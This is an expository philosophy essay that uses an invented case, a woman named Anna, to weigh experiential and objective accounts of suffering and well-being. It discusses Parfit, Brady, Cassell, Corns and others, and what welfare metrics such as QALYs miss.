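# Whether suffering includes moral compromise, regret and unfulfilled potential, and what narrow welfare measures miss

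## What suffering, well-being and a welfare metric are

In its plainest sense, suffering is undergoing something that hurts, such as a burn, a bereavement or a long stretch of dread. Philosophers disagree about what else counts. A person can act against her conscience, or leave a great talent unused, and feel little or nothing about it afterwards. Some philosophers hold that she still suffers, others that she has been harmed in a different way, and others that nothing bad has happened to her. The disagreement matters outside philosophy because health services and governments use measures of how well people's lives are going to decide how to spend money.

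An invented case helps to distinguish the positions. Anna is sixty, healthy and comfortable. At thirty-five, under pressure from her employer, she signed a safety report that she thought was misleading. At the same age she turned down a place to study composition, for which she had a rare gift. Troubled Anna and untroubled Anna are two versions of her with this same past. Troubled Anna lies awake over the report and the music she never wrote. Untroubled Anna is at ease and never thinks of either. The two clearly feel different, but whether untroubled Anna has lost anything is in dispute.

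People who argue about Anna may be answering different questions. One is whether the word "suffering" applies to her. Another is whether anything in her life is bad for her, whatever we call it. A third is what a hospital, a statistics office or a government should record about her and try to improve. Answering one of these leaves the others open. A philosopher can reserve "suffering" for what people feel, and so deny that untroubled Anna suffers, but still think that giving up music made her life worse. The same philosopher can also oppose letting any official act on that judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a theory of what is good for people has no direct moral implications, so someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still support a strict liberal ban on interfering with how others live.

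The need to measure well-being has helped shape views about what it is. The theory that well-being consists of satisfied desires is now dominant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that dominance to welfare economics. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, so economists turned to preferences, which choices can reveal. This has an odd result for Anna, who chose to turn down the composition course. An economist who infers preferences from choices would count her refusal as a satisfied preference.

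### The word "suffering"

Pain is easier to define than suffering. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling such an experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain adopted this wording that year. Under the accompanying notes, pain is distinct from activity in sensory neurons, and clinicians should respect a person's own report of it. Anna, awake at three in the morning over a signature, is probably not in pain in this sense, but she may well be suffering. Massin argues in *Suffering Pains* that pain and suffering are not identical and that neither is a type of the other.

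For suffering itself there is no agreed definition. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, sorted the candidates into three groups in *Three kinds of suffering and their relative moral significance* (2022), and restated the division in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?* (2025):

- On feeling-based theories, suffering is a matter of unpleasant sensations, such as pain, nausea or an itch.
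- On value-based theories, suffering is distress at a threat to something the person cares about.
- On objective theories, suffering is a failure to flourish, whatever the person feels.

Feeling-based and value-based theories are both experiential accounts, because on both, nobody suffers without some negative affect, meaning an unpleasant feeling. The line between them is not sharp. Kious counts regret, shame and guilt as forms of distress, alongside fear and grief, and he wonders whether such emotions might amount to suffering by themselves, without any perceived loss. If so, the value-based view is somewhat closer to the feeling-based one. He also notes that distress can accumulate, as when a patient feels guilty and then ashamed of the guilt.

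Troubled Anna suffers on the value-based view if she cares about honesty or music, and her sleeplessness suggests that she does. Untroubled Anna can suffer only on an objective theory.

### What is bad for a person

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Giving money to a charity may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, without being good for the giver. Likewise, Anna's signature may have been morally wrong without being bad for her.

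A now standard classification divides theories of well-being into three families. The British philosopher Derek Parfit set them out in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), part of his book *Reasons and Persons*.

Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, weighs pleasures and pains by how long they last and how intense they are. Troubled Anna's distress at night therefore makes her life worse, and more so the longer it lasts. Untroubled Anna feels no such distress, so neither the report nor the music adds anything bad to her life. A hedonist can still say that she is worse off than she might have been, if composing would have brought her more pleasure. But that claim is only about missed pleasure, and it would hold equally if she had turned down a pleasant job by the sea.

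Parfit doubted that pleasures have any quality in common, and described a variant of hedonism, preference-hedonism, on which an experience is a pain because the person who has it does not want it. Remorse can be a pain in this wider sense, but it can also be worth having. Freud refused pain-killing drugs near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, and on preference-hedonism his life went better for it. Suppose that troubled Anna would refuse a pill that removed her remorse, because she thinks she ought to feel it. A preference-hedonist may then have to say that she is better off with the remorse.

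Desire-fulfilment theories hold that the best life is the one that best fulfils a person's desires. Parfit rejected the unrestricted form, which implies that a person's life improves when a stranger they once felt sorry for recovers, even if they never hear of it. He gave more attention to the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life but does not require the person to know whether they were fulfilled. Parfit imagines a parent in exile whose children's lives go badly, partly through the parent's own mistakes, and who never hears of it. On the Success Theory, the parent has had a worse life, because they wanted above all to be a good parent. If Anna at thirty-five wanted to be honest in her work and to write music, both desires failed, and her later calm does not clearly undo that. That depends largely on whether desires she no longer has should still count. The Success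 Theory counts them, though Parfit allowed that this might be a weakness.

An argument from Parfit supports the same verdict without relying on what Anna used to want. He argued that a desire theorist must also consider the preferences a person would have had in the lives she did not choose. If he goes to a party, for example, he will be mildly glad he went, but if he stays at home with *King Lear*, he will be very glad he stayed. Reading gives him the better evening, even though he would never have regretted the party. Similarly, another life could have been better for someone who is always glad of the life she has. So if composing would have fulfilled stronger desires than Anna's present life does, her present life is worse for her on a theory based only on desires, even though she doesn't mind it.

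It also matters which desires count. Parfit thought it more plausible to count only global preferences, those about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. If every desire counted, he could benefit someone by addicting her to a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves her each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which is always available. Untroubled Anna presumably satisfies many small desires in a week, but on the global version they don't make her life good unless she would also prefer that life as a whole.

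According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes moral goodness and the development of one's abilities. Both Annas fall short on both, regardless of how they feel. Critics call such theories élitist because they imply that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Parfit ended by suggesting a compromise, that perhaps what is good for someone is to engage in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to. Either the activity or the desire would then have little or no value without the other. On that view, a career in composition would have done Anna hardly any good if she had no desire for it. The view also casts some doubt on the value of untroubled Anna's ease, depending on what she is at ease with.

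Parfit's sample list of bads gives less support to the view that things have gone badly for Anna. It includes being betrayed, manipulated, slandered or deceived, losing liberty or dignity, and taking pleasure in cruelty or ugliness. Neither doing wrong nor wasting a talent is on the list, so both of Anna's losses count only as goods she lacks.

That gap is common. Ill-being is the negative side of well-being, what makes a life go badly for the person who lives it, and philosophers have written much less about it. Shelly Kagan argued in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* that philosophers had wrongly assumed it would raise no special difficulty. If knowledge is good for people, he asked, what is the opposite that is bad for them? Ignorance and false belief are both candidates, and they are very different. The same question applies to Anna's gift. The opposite of developing it might be leaving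 it undeveloped, or something worse, such as ruining it.

Woodard's *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being* tests whether a feature of someone's life is a bad by imagining a neutral feature in its place, one that in itself makes no difference to how well the life goes. If the swap would make the life better, the original feature was a bad. In Woodard's example, Ash loves chocolate but one day cannot taste it. His day is worse than usual, but replacing the tasteless chocolate with a neutral event would not improve it, so he has missed a good and not suffered a bad. Troubled Anna's sleepless hours are clearly bads by this test, though a life can contain bads and still go well overall. The unwritten music seems to be a missed good, like Ash's chocolate. The signature is harder to classify because it depends on whether acting against one's conscience is bad for oneself at all.

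"Harm" adds a complication of its own, because philosophers disagree about what the comparison should be. On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person only if she would have been better off without it. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, objects that this turns every missed benefit into a harm. In one of the cases she discusses, Batman means to give Robin his golf clubs, tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off otherwise, but he has hardly come to harm. The rival account, on which harm consists in being badly off, misses a brilliant professor who takes a drug and loses a few points of IQ. Unruh's own proposal is that a person suffers harm if she has some ill-being, or if her well-being is lower than it was before. (She adds that "suffering harm", in her usage, need not involve felt suffering.)

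Whether untroubled Anna was harmed depends on which account we use. On the counterfactual account, turning down the place harmed her if she would have had a better life as a composer. On Unruh's account it did not, because she never had that life to lose, although she might have lost something if her talent faded over the twenty-five years. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh of the London School of Economics calls counterfactual accounts dominant, but argues that in most standard cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that she would not have been. If that holds for ordinary injuries, it surely holds for a musical career that never began.

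### What to measure or pursue

A welfare metric is a number for comparing how well people's lives go. Examples are the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is built on health scores, and the WELLBY, which is built on life-satisfaction ratings. A value specification is a written or learned statement of what counts as better or worse, which a policy or an AI system has to follow. A statistics office can publish a metric without telling anyone to raise it, but once a ministry makes raising it the goal, the metric becomes part of a value specification, and the goal no longer includes anything the metric leaves out.

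Choosing a welfare metric means choosing among Parfit's families of theories, knowingly or not. According to *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady*, a hedonist would grade an illness's severity by the amount of pain, a desire theorist by the desires it frustrates, and a list theorist by the particular goods it takes away. Psychologists who study happiness usually ask people how content they are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many of them assume a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. By that standard Anna, who is untroubled, is doing fine. Some psychologists reject that assumption. Martin Seligman, a leader in the field, thinks researchers should look at engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as positive emotion, and a questionnaire covering these might at least include a question about Anna's music.

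### An act, a feeling and an absence

Anna's troubles are of different types, which is a large part of why the definitions disagree about her. Moral compromise is something she did. It means acting, or going along with others, against one's own moral convictions, under pressure or for gain. Regret is a feeling, which she has in only one of the two versions of the story. Unfulfilled potential is the absence of something valuable, a capacity or aim that a person could have realised but did not.

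A definition of suffering that suits one of these may fit the others badly. Defining it as distress at a threat to what one cares about suits regret, but covers the signature only through the distress that followed, and the unwritten music only if Anna minds. Defining it as a failure to flourish suits an unused gift better, but is awkward for regret, since we might expect someone who is otherwise flourishing to regret having done wrong. Wayne Sumner, whom Woodard quotes, holds that missing goods alone can bring the value of a life down to zero but never below it. If he is right, the music Anna did not write could make her life much less good, but not bad. His point does not set the same limit on the signature if acting against one's conscience is itself a bad.

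## The view that suffering must be felt

If you ask people to list kinds of suffering, most will mention bodily miseries such as nausea, thirst and extreme cold, along with remorse, loneliness, shame and regret. In *Suffering as Experiential*, the philosopher Michael Brady (2022) gives a list like this and asks what the items have in common. His answer is that they are all very unpleasant to go through. This is one of several experiential accounts. Their proponents agree that troubled Anna suffers and untroubled Anna does not. They disagree about what suffering requires besides an unpleasant feeling, and so about how much of troubled Anna's remorse counts as suffering.

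### Feeling bad overall

Mayerfeld (1999) gives the simplest account in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility*. He defines suffering as feeling bad overall at a given moment, and happiness as feeling good overall. A woman with a sore foot who is dancing at her daughter's wedding has an unpleasant sensation, but she probably feels good on balance, so she isn't suffering. Mayerfeld also distinguishes suffering from physical pain and from frustrated desire, since a person can fail to get what she wants and feel fine.

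On this account, remorse and regret count as suffering whenever they hurt enough to make the person feel bad on balance. Troubled Anna suffers at three in the morning. She isn't suffering at lunch with friends the next day if she is mostly enjoying herself, even if she still feels a little guilty. She suffered while signing the report only if she felt wretched at the time, and she may have felt mainly relief that the argument with her employer was over. The sadness caused by her unfulfilled wish to compose counts, but the lack of fulfillment itself doesn't.

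The standard objection is that "feeling bad" does not pick out any one feeling. Grief, nausea and shame are all ways of suffering, but someone who attends carefully to each will not find a sensation common to all three. Nausea is felt in the stomach, while shame has no particular location and comes with thoughts about how one looks to other people. Fred Feldman called this the heterogeneity problem, though Massin explains that he was asking what all pleasures share that makes them pleasures. Parfit had a similar doubt.

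A defender of Mayerfeld can answer that feeling bad overall need not be a single sensation. It could be a summary of everything the person is feeling, much as a day can be unpleasant overall without the same unpleasantness running through it. That seems fair, but it leaves open what makes the summary bad. Intensity doesn't explain it. In *The World According to Suffering*, Kauppinen (2019) agrees with Brady that boredom can amount to suffering without being intensely unpleasant. He adds the case of partial hearing loss, which isn't painful but can make conversation hard to follow and music unlistenable. Stepping on a Lego brick really hurts, but he wouldn't claim to be suffering when he does it. Perhaps the summary is bad because the person is against feeling this way. But then the account is no longer purely about feeling, because suffering depends partly on her attitude.

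### Minding the feeling

Brady makes that attitude part of the definition. In his book *Suffering and Virtue* (2018) he proposed that suffering is negative affect that the person minds. On the full version, a person suffers when, and only when, she has both of these:

- an unpleasant experience, which consists of a sensation and a desire that the sensation not be occurring
- an occurrent desire that this unpleasant experience not be occurring

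So one desire, about the sensation, makes it unpleasant, and a second, about the unpleasant experience, turns it into suffering. Brady calls a desire "occurrent" when it is active at the time, meaning that it motivates the person, draws her attention to certain options or feelings, or enters into her deliberation. Most of our desires do none of this at any given moment. Anna presumably wants her house not to burn down, but on an ordinary day that desire has no effect on her.

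Brady uses the double desire to explain why trivial discomforts need not be suffering. Critics worried that a mild but persistent itch would count as suffering. Düringer (2023), in *Like a Fly Against a Pane of Glass*, reports Brady's reply that we would like the itch to end, but often that is the only desire involved, so the itch is unpleasant without being suffering. The definition also avoids the heterogeneity problem, because grief, nausea and shame are united by the person's desire to be rid of them and don't have to feel alike.

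Troubled Anna fits this definition well. Her guilt is unpleasant, and her wish for it to stop occupies her all night. She gets up, makes tea, tries to read, and drafts letters to her old employer in her head. Brady describes a similar case, a man whose relationship has ended. He cries himself to sleep every night, full of regret about what he could have done differently, then gets up in the morning and has a productive, sociable day. Brady thinks the man suffers each night, and that much of the misery of regret comes in quiet moments like these, when there is nothing else to do. He suspects that people prone to it often keep busy for that reason.

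On this view, moral compromise and unfulfilled potential contribute to suffering only by causing a feeling that the person minds. If Anna felt only wistful about music, and enjoyed the feeling, she would not be suffering over it.

### A threat to the person

The physician Eric Cassell thought that doctors often cause suffering while treating disease. *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine* (Cassell, 1982) describes a thirty-five-year-old sculptor with metastatic breast cancer. She was in severe pain, but she also suffered from what the disease and its treatment did to her appearance and abilities, including the loss of strength in the hand she sculpted with. She also suffered because she expected every future day to bring more sickness. She described some parts of her illness as painful or distressing but not as sources of suffering, and nobody could have predicted which without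 asking her.

Cassell defined suffering as severe distress over events that threaten a person's "intactness". He saw a person as much more than a mind. She also has a past, a family, roles, activities that are part of how she sees herself, a secret life, and a future she expects, which may include a belief in her own creative ability. Damage to any of these can make her suffer, and the same pain may or may not involve suffering, depending on what it means to her. One patient controlled the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine while she believed it was sciatica, but needed much more once she learned that it came from a spreading cancer. Patients with kidney stones can writhe in pain and still say that they are not suffering, because they know what is causing the pain.

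This account suits Anna's losses better than Mayerfeld's or Brady's does, because it connects her distress to what she is distressed about. Cassell lists the loss of a life's work among the injuries that almost always cause suffering. He also says that people who lose only a dream, but one that might have come true, can be greatly distressed. Anna's unwritten music is close to that. The signature threatens her idea of herself as an honest person. But the definition requires severe distress, so neither the compromise nor the unused gift is suffering by itself, and untroubled Anna would say she is not suffering if we asked her.

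Cassell wrote that sadness or grief is only the outward expression of an injury to the person, not the injury itself. So he could allow that untroubled Anna has an injury she doesn't feel, though on his definition it would not be suffering. But he also wrote that people can grow in response to damage, as when an athlete who can no longer run takes up another sport. Anna may have grown in a similar way through whatever she did instead of composing, so she may no longer be injured.

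Regret fits Cassell's account less easily. He thought that suffering always involves the future, because a situation can make someone suffer only if it affects how she sees what is coming. Anna signed twenty-five years ago. Cassell could say that she dreads living with that signature for the rest of her life, and at sixty she may well feel that the music will now never get written. Still, it seems possible to be miserable about something one did without thinking about the future.

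Cassell's definition may also be too strict. Kauppinen accepts that suffering can lead to a threat of disintegration, but considers it far too strong to make that threat part of the definition. He describes an evening with an infected wisdom tooth when he could think of nothing else and could not sit, stand or lie down. That sounds like suffering, but he doesn't describe any threat to who he was. Bueno-Gómez (2017), in *Conceptualizing suffering and pain*, objects that nobody is intact to begin with, since people are never fully coherent or transparent to themselves. She adds that some people use suffering to affirm who they are. One patient wanted to be present even for the pain, and thought that not being present would make them suffer.

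The philosopher Fredrik Svenaeus accepted that it is hard to say what makes a person whole, and proposed thinking of a life as a story. He sees suffering as an alienated mood in which a person no longer feels at home in the world and is estranged from her body, her dealings with other people and the values she lives by. A mood doesn't need a definite object, so this account could cover someone like Anna who had never thought of the music as a loss but felt like a stranger in her own comfortable life. It would not cover untroubled Anna, because she is at ease. Bueno-Gómez doubts that a life has one story, because people reinterpret their past so often, and she thinks alienation describes only some experiences of suffering.

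Kious's version of the value-based view defines suffering as distress at a threat to something the person cares about. It avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't require a threat to the whole person. Anna suffers if she cares about honesty or music and feels distress at a threat to it.

On any of these versions, a person can suffer over something that isn't real. Suppose Anna's gift was never as rare as she believed, and she would have failed as a composer. Then she had no great potential to waste, but she is just as distressed, and so she suffers just as much. Kauppinen says much the same about someone who grieves for a person who has in fact survived an accident and is about to come home.

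### Why limit the word to what people feel

People who hold experiential accounts don't regard the verdict on untroubled Anna as a problem, partly because their accounts explain why suffering is bad for the sufferer. Brady starts from pain, which nearly everyone agrees is bad because it hurts. There is no more basic explanation to give someone who doesn't understand this. Chronic pain also costs the British health service about £10 billion a year, by some estimates, which is bad too but doesn't explain what is bad about being in pain. Brady thinks suffering in general is likewise bad because of how it feels, and that any damage to a person's ability to act is an additional harm, however terrible.

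The view also helps explain why suffering is urgent. Kauppinen treats it as a platitude that anyone has some reason to relieve anyone's suffering if they can. Mayerfeld goes further, holding that the badness of suffering itself obliges us to prevent it, and that this duty is much stronger than most of us acknowledge. He also thinks we can measure suffering and compare it between people, though never easily. These claims are easy to understand if suffering is something that hurts, but if Anna is suffering while untroubled, it is much harder to say what relieving her suffering would involve. A friend who persuaded her that she had wasted her gift would hardly relieve her suffering, and might well cause some.

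Massin similarly argues that we have compassion for other people's suffering and not for their pains, because suffering is an attitude, which a person can express, while a pain is a sensation in some part of the body. He also notes that torturers can cause intense suffering without any pain, by waterboarding or sensory deprivation. So the view that suffering must be felt does not imply that it must be physical, and remorse can be suffering just as fully as a toothache can.

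The view also keeps the word from covering every misfortune. English speakers say that a football team suffered a defeat or that a coastline suffers erosion. Brady accepts both uses but denies that they show what suffering is. Someone who took the team's defeat as evidence that suffering can go unfelt would have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't show that coastlines can suffer.

However, the link with urgency may be weaker than it looks. Kious argues that if value-based suffering has moral weight, the weight should lie in the distress, and that it is usually a mistake to attach great importance to relieving that distress for its own sake. Anna's case makes this plausible. A sedative could take away all her suffering over the report without undoing any damage the report had done. We have a reason to respond to suffering because it hurts, but that doesn't settle how strong the reason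 is compared with reasons to deal with what the person is suffering about.

### Corns's objections to Brady

Kauppinen thinks Brady's account of suffering may well be the leading one in analytic philosophy. In 2022 the philosopher Jennifer Corns, who holds that suffering is significantly disrupted agency, raised five objections to it, and Brady replied to three. One is that infants may not be capable of desires about their own desires. Brady answers that even a one-year-old can mind an unpleasant noise. The other two objections he answered bear more directly on Anna.

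Unpleasant experiences typically become suffering when they are about something that matters to the person, or that she thinks matters, and a theory of suffering ought to explain why. Corns argued that Brady's can't, because if we typically want any unpleasant experience to stop, then any unpleasant experience will typically be suffering, whether or not it is about something important. Brady replies that Corns has overlooked the word "occurrent". We may want all our unpleasant experiences to stop, but few of those desires are active, and importance often activates one. Anna might have a slight headache and a slight feeling of guilt on the same evening, and want to be rid of both. Only the guilt holds her attention, because the report could have put people in danger.

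This reply seems to work, but it makes importance only one possible cause of suffering. Someone's distress at a dripping tap they can't stop listening to might meet Brady's definition just as well as Anna's guilt does. Cassell would presumably not count that distress as suffering, though people who have been kept awake by a dripping tap may agree with Brady.

Corns's other objection is about what suffering is good for. Remorse is useful because it moves people to apologise and make amends. Corns argued that the unpleasantness alone is enough to do this, and that wanting it to stop adds nothing. That desire can even do harm, because a person who wants above all to feel better may harden her heart instead of making amends.

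Brady argues that unpleasant remorse is not enough unless the person also minds it. Otherwise, she may stop thinking about the wrong she did, or be too lethargic or selfish to do anything about it. He also argues that someone who feels only mildly guilty about doing something terrible has not responded appropriately, because she should have remorse that she minds a great deal. Similarly, he thinks mildly unpleasant feelings are an inadequate response to the death of a loved one.

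Brady is right that faint guilt is a poor response to a serious wrong, but this may show only that remorse should be strong. He explains that remorse is appropriate when it is intense enough, or about something important enough, to make a person want it to stop. That makes the desire sound like a by-product of good remorse. It is also unclear how his reply deals with the hardened heart. Anna's wish to be rid of her guilt could lead her to write to the regulator or to take a sleeping pill, and nothing about the wish itself favours writing the letter.

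### The penitent who wants to keep her remorse

The version of troubled Anna who would refuse a pill for her remorse doesn't want it to end, yet most of us would say that she suffers. Brady's definition seems to imply that she doesn't, because she lacks the occurrent desire that the experience stop. Brady also explains unpleasantness by a desire, so if Anna has no desire against the sensation either, his account implies that her remorse is not even unpleasant.

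Kauppinen makes this objection with the example of a mother whose child has died in an accident. He thinks it would be curious if she wanted her grief to end, since she finds it the right response to what happened. She wants her child to come back. Thinking about her own state would interrupt her grieving, because grief is about the child.

The penitent is especially awkward for Brady because, in his reply to Corns, he says that serious wrongdoing calls for remorse that the wrongdoer minds a great deal. But the more completely someone accepts her remorse as deserved, the less she seems to mind it. A perfect penitent might then not suffer at all, which by Brady's account would be the wrong response to what she had done.

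Brady could accept that some penitents don't suffer. Cassell observed that people who come closer to God through great pain may feel triumph and have no sense of having suffered. But Anna is miserable, so Brady would do better to say that she has two conflicting desires. She wants the remorse to stop, and at a higher level she wants to go on feeling it, much as a runner can want the burning in her legs to stop and also want to keep running into it. This reply is easier to defend because Brady's occurrent desires need only affect what the person attends to, does or considers, and don't have to be felt longings. If Anna turns on the radio to drown out the memory, then switches it off because she thinks she is being a coward, she shows signs of both desires.

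*Suffering is bad* (2023) offers some independent support for this. It argues that everyone is necessarily disposed to be against their own suffering experiences as such, because those experiences are so aversive. If that is right, Anna may value her remorse as an acknowledgement of what she did, but she can't value its painfulness for its own sake. But Brady's definition requires an active desire for the experience to stop, which is more than a disposition to be against it.

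Kauppinen foresees the two-desire reply and rejects it. He thinks no one would insist that the mother wants her grief to end unless they were already attached to the theory, and that the claim doesn't match what grief is like. Düringer agrees with him and discusses remorse. She notes that Brady can say a remorseful person may be attending to the wrong she did and not to her own feelings. But she thinks he must still accept an unwelcome consequence of his view, that the person's remorse is suffering because it involves an unpleasantness she wants to end.

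Kauppinen's own solution is to make the desire about the world. He begins with John Hick's suggestion that to suffer is to "wish violently or obsessively that our situation were otherwise". In Kauppinen's version, the person sees her situation as calling for a change, feels a desire for that change, and believes that for now she cannot bring it about. This amounts to suffering when it is pervasive enough, either because it affects how she sees most things or because her thoughts keep returning to one thing. Anna wishes she had not signed, can't undo it, and thinks about it whenever the house is quiet. On this account she is suffering, whether or not she wants her remorse to end.

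Brady objected to Hick that a criminal might accept her suffering as just, and so not wish her situation were different. Kauppinen replies that this depends on what we include in her situation. If the punishment is hard labour, she wants the labour to stop, but also accepts that it is just for her to be in a situation she wants to change. This is very close to the two-desire reply that Kauppinen rejects when Brady makes it, so needing two levels can't by itself count against Brady's account. A better reason to prefer Kauppinen's account is that it relies on a desire we would expect any penitent to have, the desire not to have done the wrong, while Brady has to attribute to Anna a desire she sincerely denies.

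Düringer also doubts Kauppinen's account. She agrees that people who suffer see the world in a darker light, but suspects that this is a symptom of suffering rather than suffering itself. The puzzle about the penitent hardly arises on Cassell's definition, because severe distress at a threat to the person is enough for suffering, even if the penitent has no attitude towards her distress.

Anna's acceptance could also go further. She might apologise to the people the report misled and eventually think about the signature without pain, even if she still judged what she did as harshly as ever. On all of these accounts, including Kauppinen's, she would then no longer be suffering over it.

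## The view that a person can suffer without feeling it

On objective accounts of suffering, a person can suffer while feeling fine, because suffering depends on the state of her agency or of her life as a whole. Some of these accounts imply that untroubled Anna is suffering at sixty, although she sleeps well and would be puzzled to be told so. Even Corns, who has the most developed of these theories, concedes in a passage quoted by Brady that it may at first seem strange to speak of suffering that the sufferer never notices. People who accept that such suffering is possible usually have much worse cases than Anna's in mind.

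### The cases behind it

Tyler Tate, a paediatrician at Stanford, and Robert Pearlman describe three people they think are suffering: a child in a sexually abusive relationship who has never known anything else, a drug user who pays for heroin through prostitution, and a billionaire so driven by greed and the desire for recognition that he seldom sees his family. Nelson notes in *Suffering and Intellectual (Dis)Ability* (2025) that they would hold this view even if all three people denied they were suffering.

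The child is the most persuasive example. Hardly anyone would ask how she feels before deciding that she needs help, and it seems worse if she has stopped minding. The billionaire's case is less clear, since he may only be missing something good, as Ash was when he couldn't taste his chocolate. An experiential theorist can agree that the child is being gravely harmed and needs rescuing today, and deny only that "suffering" is the right word for harm she doesn't feel. So both sides can accept that the child's case shows feelings are a poor guide to who needs help.

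Tate argues more generally in *Objective Suffering* (2025) that people can be wrong about whether they are suffering, just as they can be wrong about whether they are seriously ill. Cassell thought the only way to find out whether someone was suffering was to ask them. Tate cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who observed that someone can care a great deal about something without realising it. Untroubled Anna may care about music more than she knows, but caring about something is not the same as being distressed about it. Experiential accounts also allow for some mistakes about suffering. If a man insists that he is over his divorce while snapping at everyone he meets, we might reasonably say that he is suffering and hasn't noticed.

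Ordinary speech also gives objective accounts some support. Corns points out that when survivors of torture or war describe what they suffered, they include hunger and lasting injuries along with fear. In 2025, Brady suggested that an experiential theorist can reply that the hunger and injuries belong on the list because they made the experience worse. By the same reasoning, someone in prison suffers the injustice of her sentence only if she knows it is unjust. Brady admits that an objectivist will see his reply as a restatement of the experiential view, and he doesn't claim to win the argument. Tate adds that relatives often describe sedated or unconscious patients as suffering, and he thinks no theory can dismiss so much ordinary talk. He may be right, but the relatives might say this because they aren't sure the patient feels nothing.

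### Corns: suffering as disrupted agency

For Corns (2024), in *Pain and Suffering*, suffering is a significant disruption to agency. She uses "agency" for much more than deliberate choice. An agent, in her sense, meets three conditions:

- It is an individual distinct from its environment.
- It can use its capacities to change that environment.
- It does so in accordance with norms that concern its integrity as that kind of agent.

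A human being is many kinds of agent at once. Anna is a biological agent when she eats and sleeps, a psychological agent when she thinks and plans, and a social agent when she deals with other people. She is also an agent in narrower roles, such as friend, employee or football supporter. Each form of agency has its own capacities and norms, so her agency can be disrupted in several ways. Illness may take away a capacity. Her environment may change, for example by leaving her without clean water or anyone to talk to. Or she may try to live up to her idea of a good teacher or mother and find that she can't.

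None of this requires an unpleasant feeling. Corns doesn't count bumping an elbow as suffering, because it hurts but disrupts very little, while a raging headache can qualify. People can also fail to notice a disruption because they are too young or, as Düringer suggests in discussing the theory, because it comes on very gradually. On Corns's theory, someone who loses her hearing over ten years and stops going to dinners without deciding to could be suffering well before she minds.

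The theory implies that suffering is extremely common, because nobody can satisfy all the norms of all her roles at once. A parent with a deadline, for example, is probably failing at something on most days. Corns accepts that our existence is "littered with suffering" and sees no reason to assume that suffering is rare, but she denies that all of it matters equally or creates the same duty to help. She also thinks that suffering is always bad for the form of agency it disrupts but not always for the whole person, who may develop other abilities as a result. "It is sometimes very good for me to suffer," she writes. So even if untroubled Anna were suffering on this theory, it would not follow that her life had gone badly.

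Brady argues that people can have their agency disrupted without suffering, and can suffer without having their agency disrupted. People who have just fallen in love often can't eat, sleep or concentrate, and they neglect their friends and work, but they are blissfully happy. The pleasure of heroin is also very disruptive while it lasts. Brady then gives a case without any strong feeling. He imagines belonging to an élite student drinking society that holds lavish banquets and sneers at the poor. The university has banned the society, but he doesn't know yet. The ban has badly disrupted one of his forms of agency, but it is hard to believe that he is suffering. The man who cries himself to sleep and then has a productive day is suffering, but Brady can find little or no disruption to his agency.

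Corns could consistently accept that the lover and the club member suffer, since she already thinks that suffering is everywhere and sometimes good for the person overall. But if someone who is blissfully in love counts as suffering, we learn very little about untroubled Anna when we are told that she suffers too. The man who cries at night is a more serious problem, because no one wants to deny that he suffers. Corns would have to find some disruption in the crying itself, but he had nothing else to do at the time except fall asleep.

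Düringer agrees that people who suffer plan and do much less than they used to, but she thinks this is a symptom and that a good account would explain what is stopping them.

### Suffering as a failure to flourish

Other objective accounts start from a picture of a good human life. *The Suffering Body* (van Hooft, 2000) gives an Aristotelian version, in which each aspect of a person has its own internal tendencies and suffering is the frustration of those tendencies, whatever the person's state of mind. Animals and other organisms can suffer in this sense too. According to Nelson, van Hooft distinguishes four levels of human functioning: biological, appetitive (our wants and drives), deliberative and contemplative. A barely conscious patient may feel no discomfort, but on this account she still suffers because her condition stops her from looking for meaning in her life.

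Eleonore Stump's version, in *Wandering in Darkness* (2010), extends to moral failure. She writes that even if a wrongdoer feels no pain over the evil he does, "his life suffers because of it". In her example, as Tate describes it, we suppose that the Nazi leader Hermann Göring got great satisfaction from a life devoted to evil. Stump thinks we still wouldn't change places with him, even if our own lives were going quite badly, and that our reluctance shows something was bad about his life.

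Someone may be reluctant to become Göring because she doesn't want to be responsible for mass murder. That is a moral reason, and it doesn't show that Göring was badly off. Also, saying that a man's life suffers from wrongdoing might mean only that the life is damaged, as a coastline is by erosion, and not that the man himself suffers.

All these accounts depend on a standard of flourishing, and one that is neither too rigid nor too loose is hard to find. A standard that is the same for everyone leaves little room for different kinds of good life. Nelson reports that Tate revised his account for this reason. On the revised account, a person suffers when something prevents her from flourishing in a way available to her in her circumstances. The barely conscious patient then suffers only if, for example, her carers fail to keep her comfortable or to treat her with dignity.

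Kious (2023), in *Suffering and the dilemmas of pediatric care*, finds this standard too loose. If it depends on the individual's circumstances, he argues, we need to know how much it can vary, and flourishing might mean nothing more than being in whatever state one is in. Tate also held that flourishing essentially involves receiving care from others. Kious objects that this leaves the importance of care unexplained, and thinks that care should also be a means to flourishing, not only a part of it. He offers a revised account but doubts that even this would tell doctors how to treat some severely ill children.

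### Does untroubled Anna suffer?

Untroubled Anna falls short of flourishing on most of these accounts. For van Hooft, her rare, unused gift is presumably a frustrated tendency at one of the higher levels. For Stump, the misleading report is a bad thing in her life, whether or not she thinks about it. Tate's revised account is harder to apply. A life in music was available to Anna, but he requires that something prevent her from flourishing, and nobody stopped her from taking up the place she turned down. She may also have flourished in some other way over the next twenty-five years, and a theorist of flourishing would have to say whether one unused gift matters much if she used several others.

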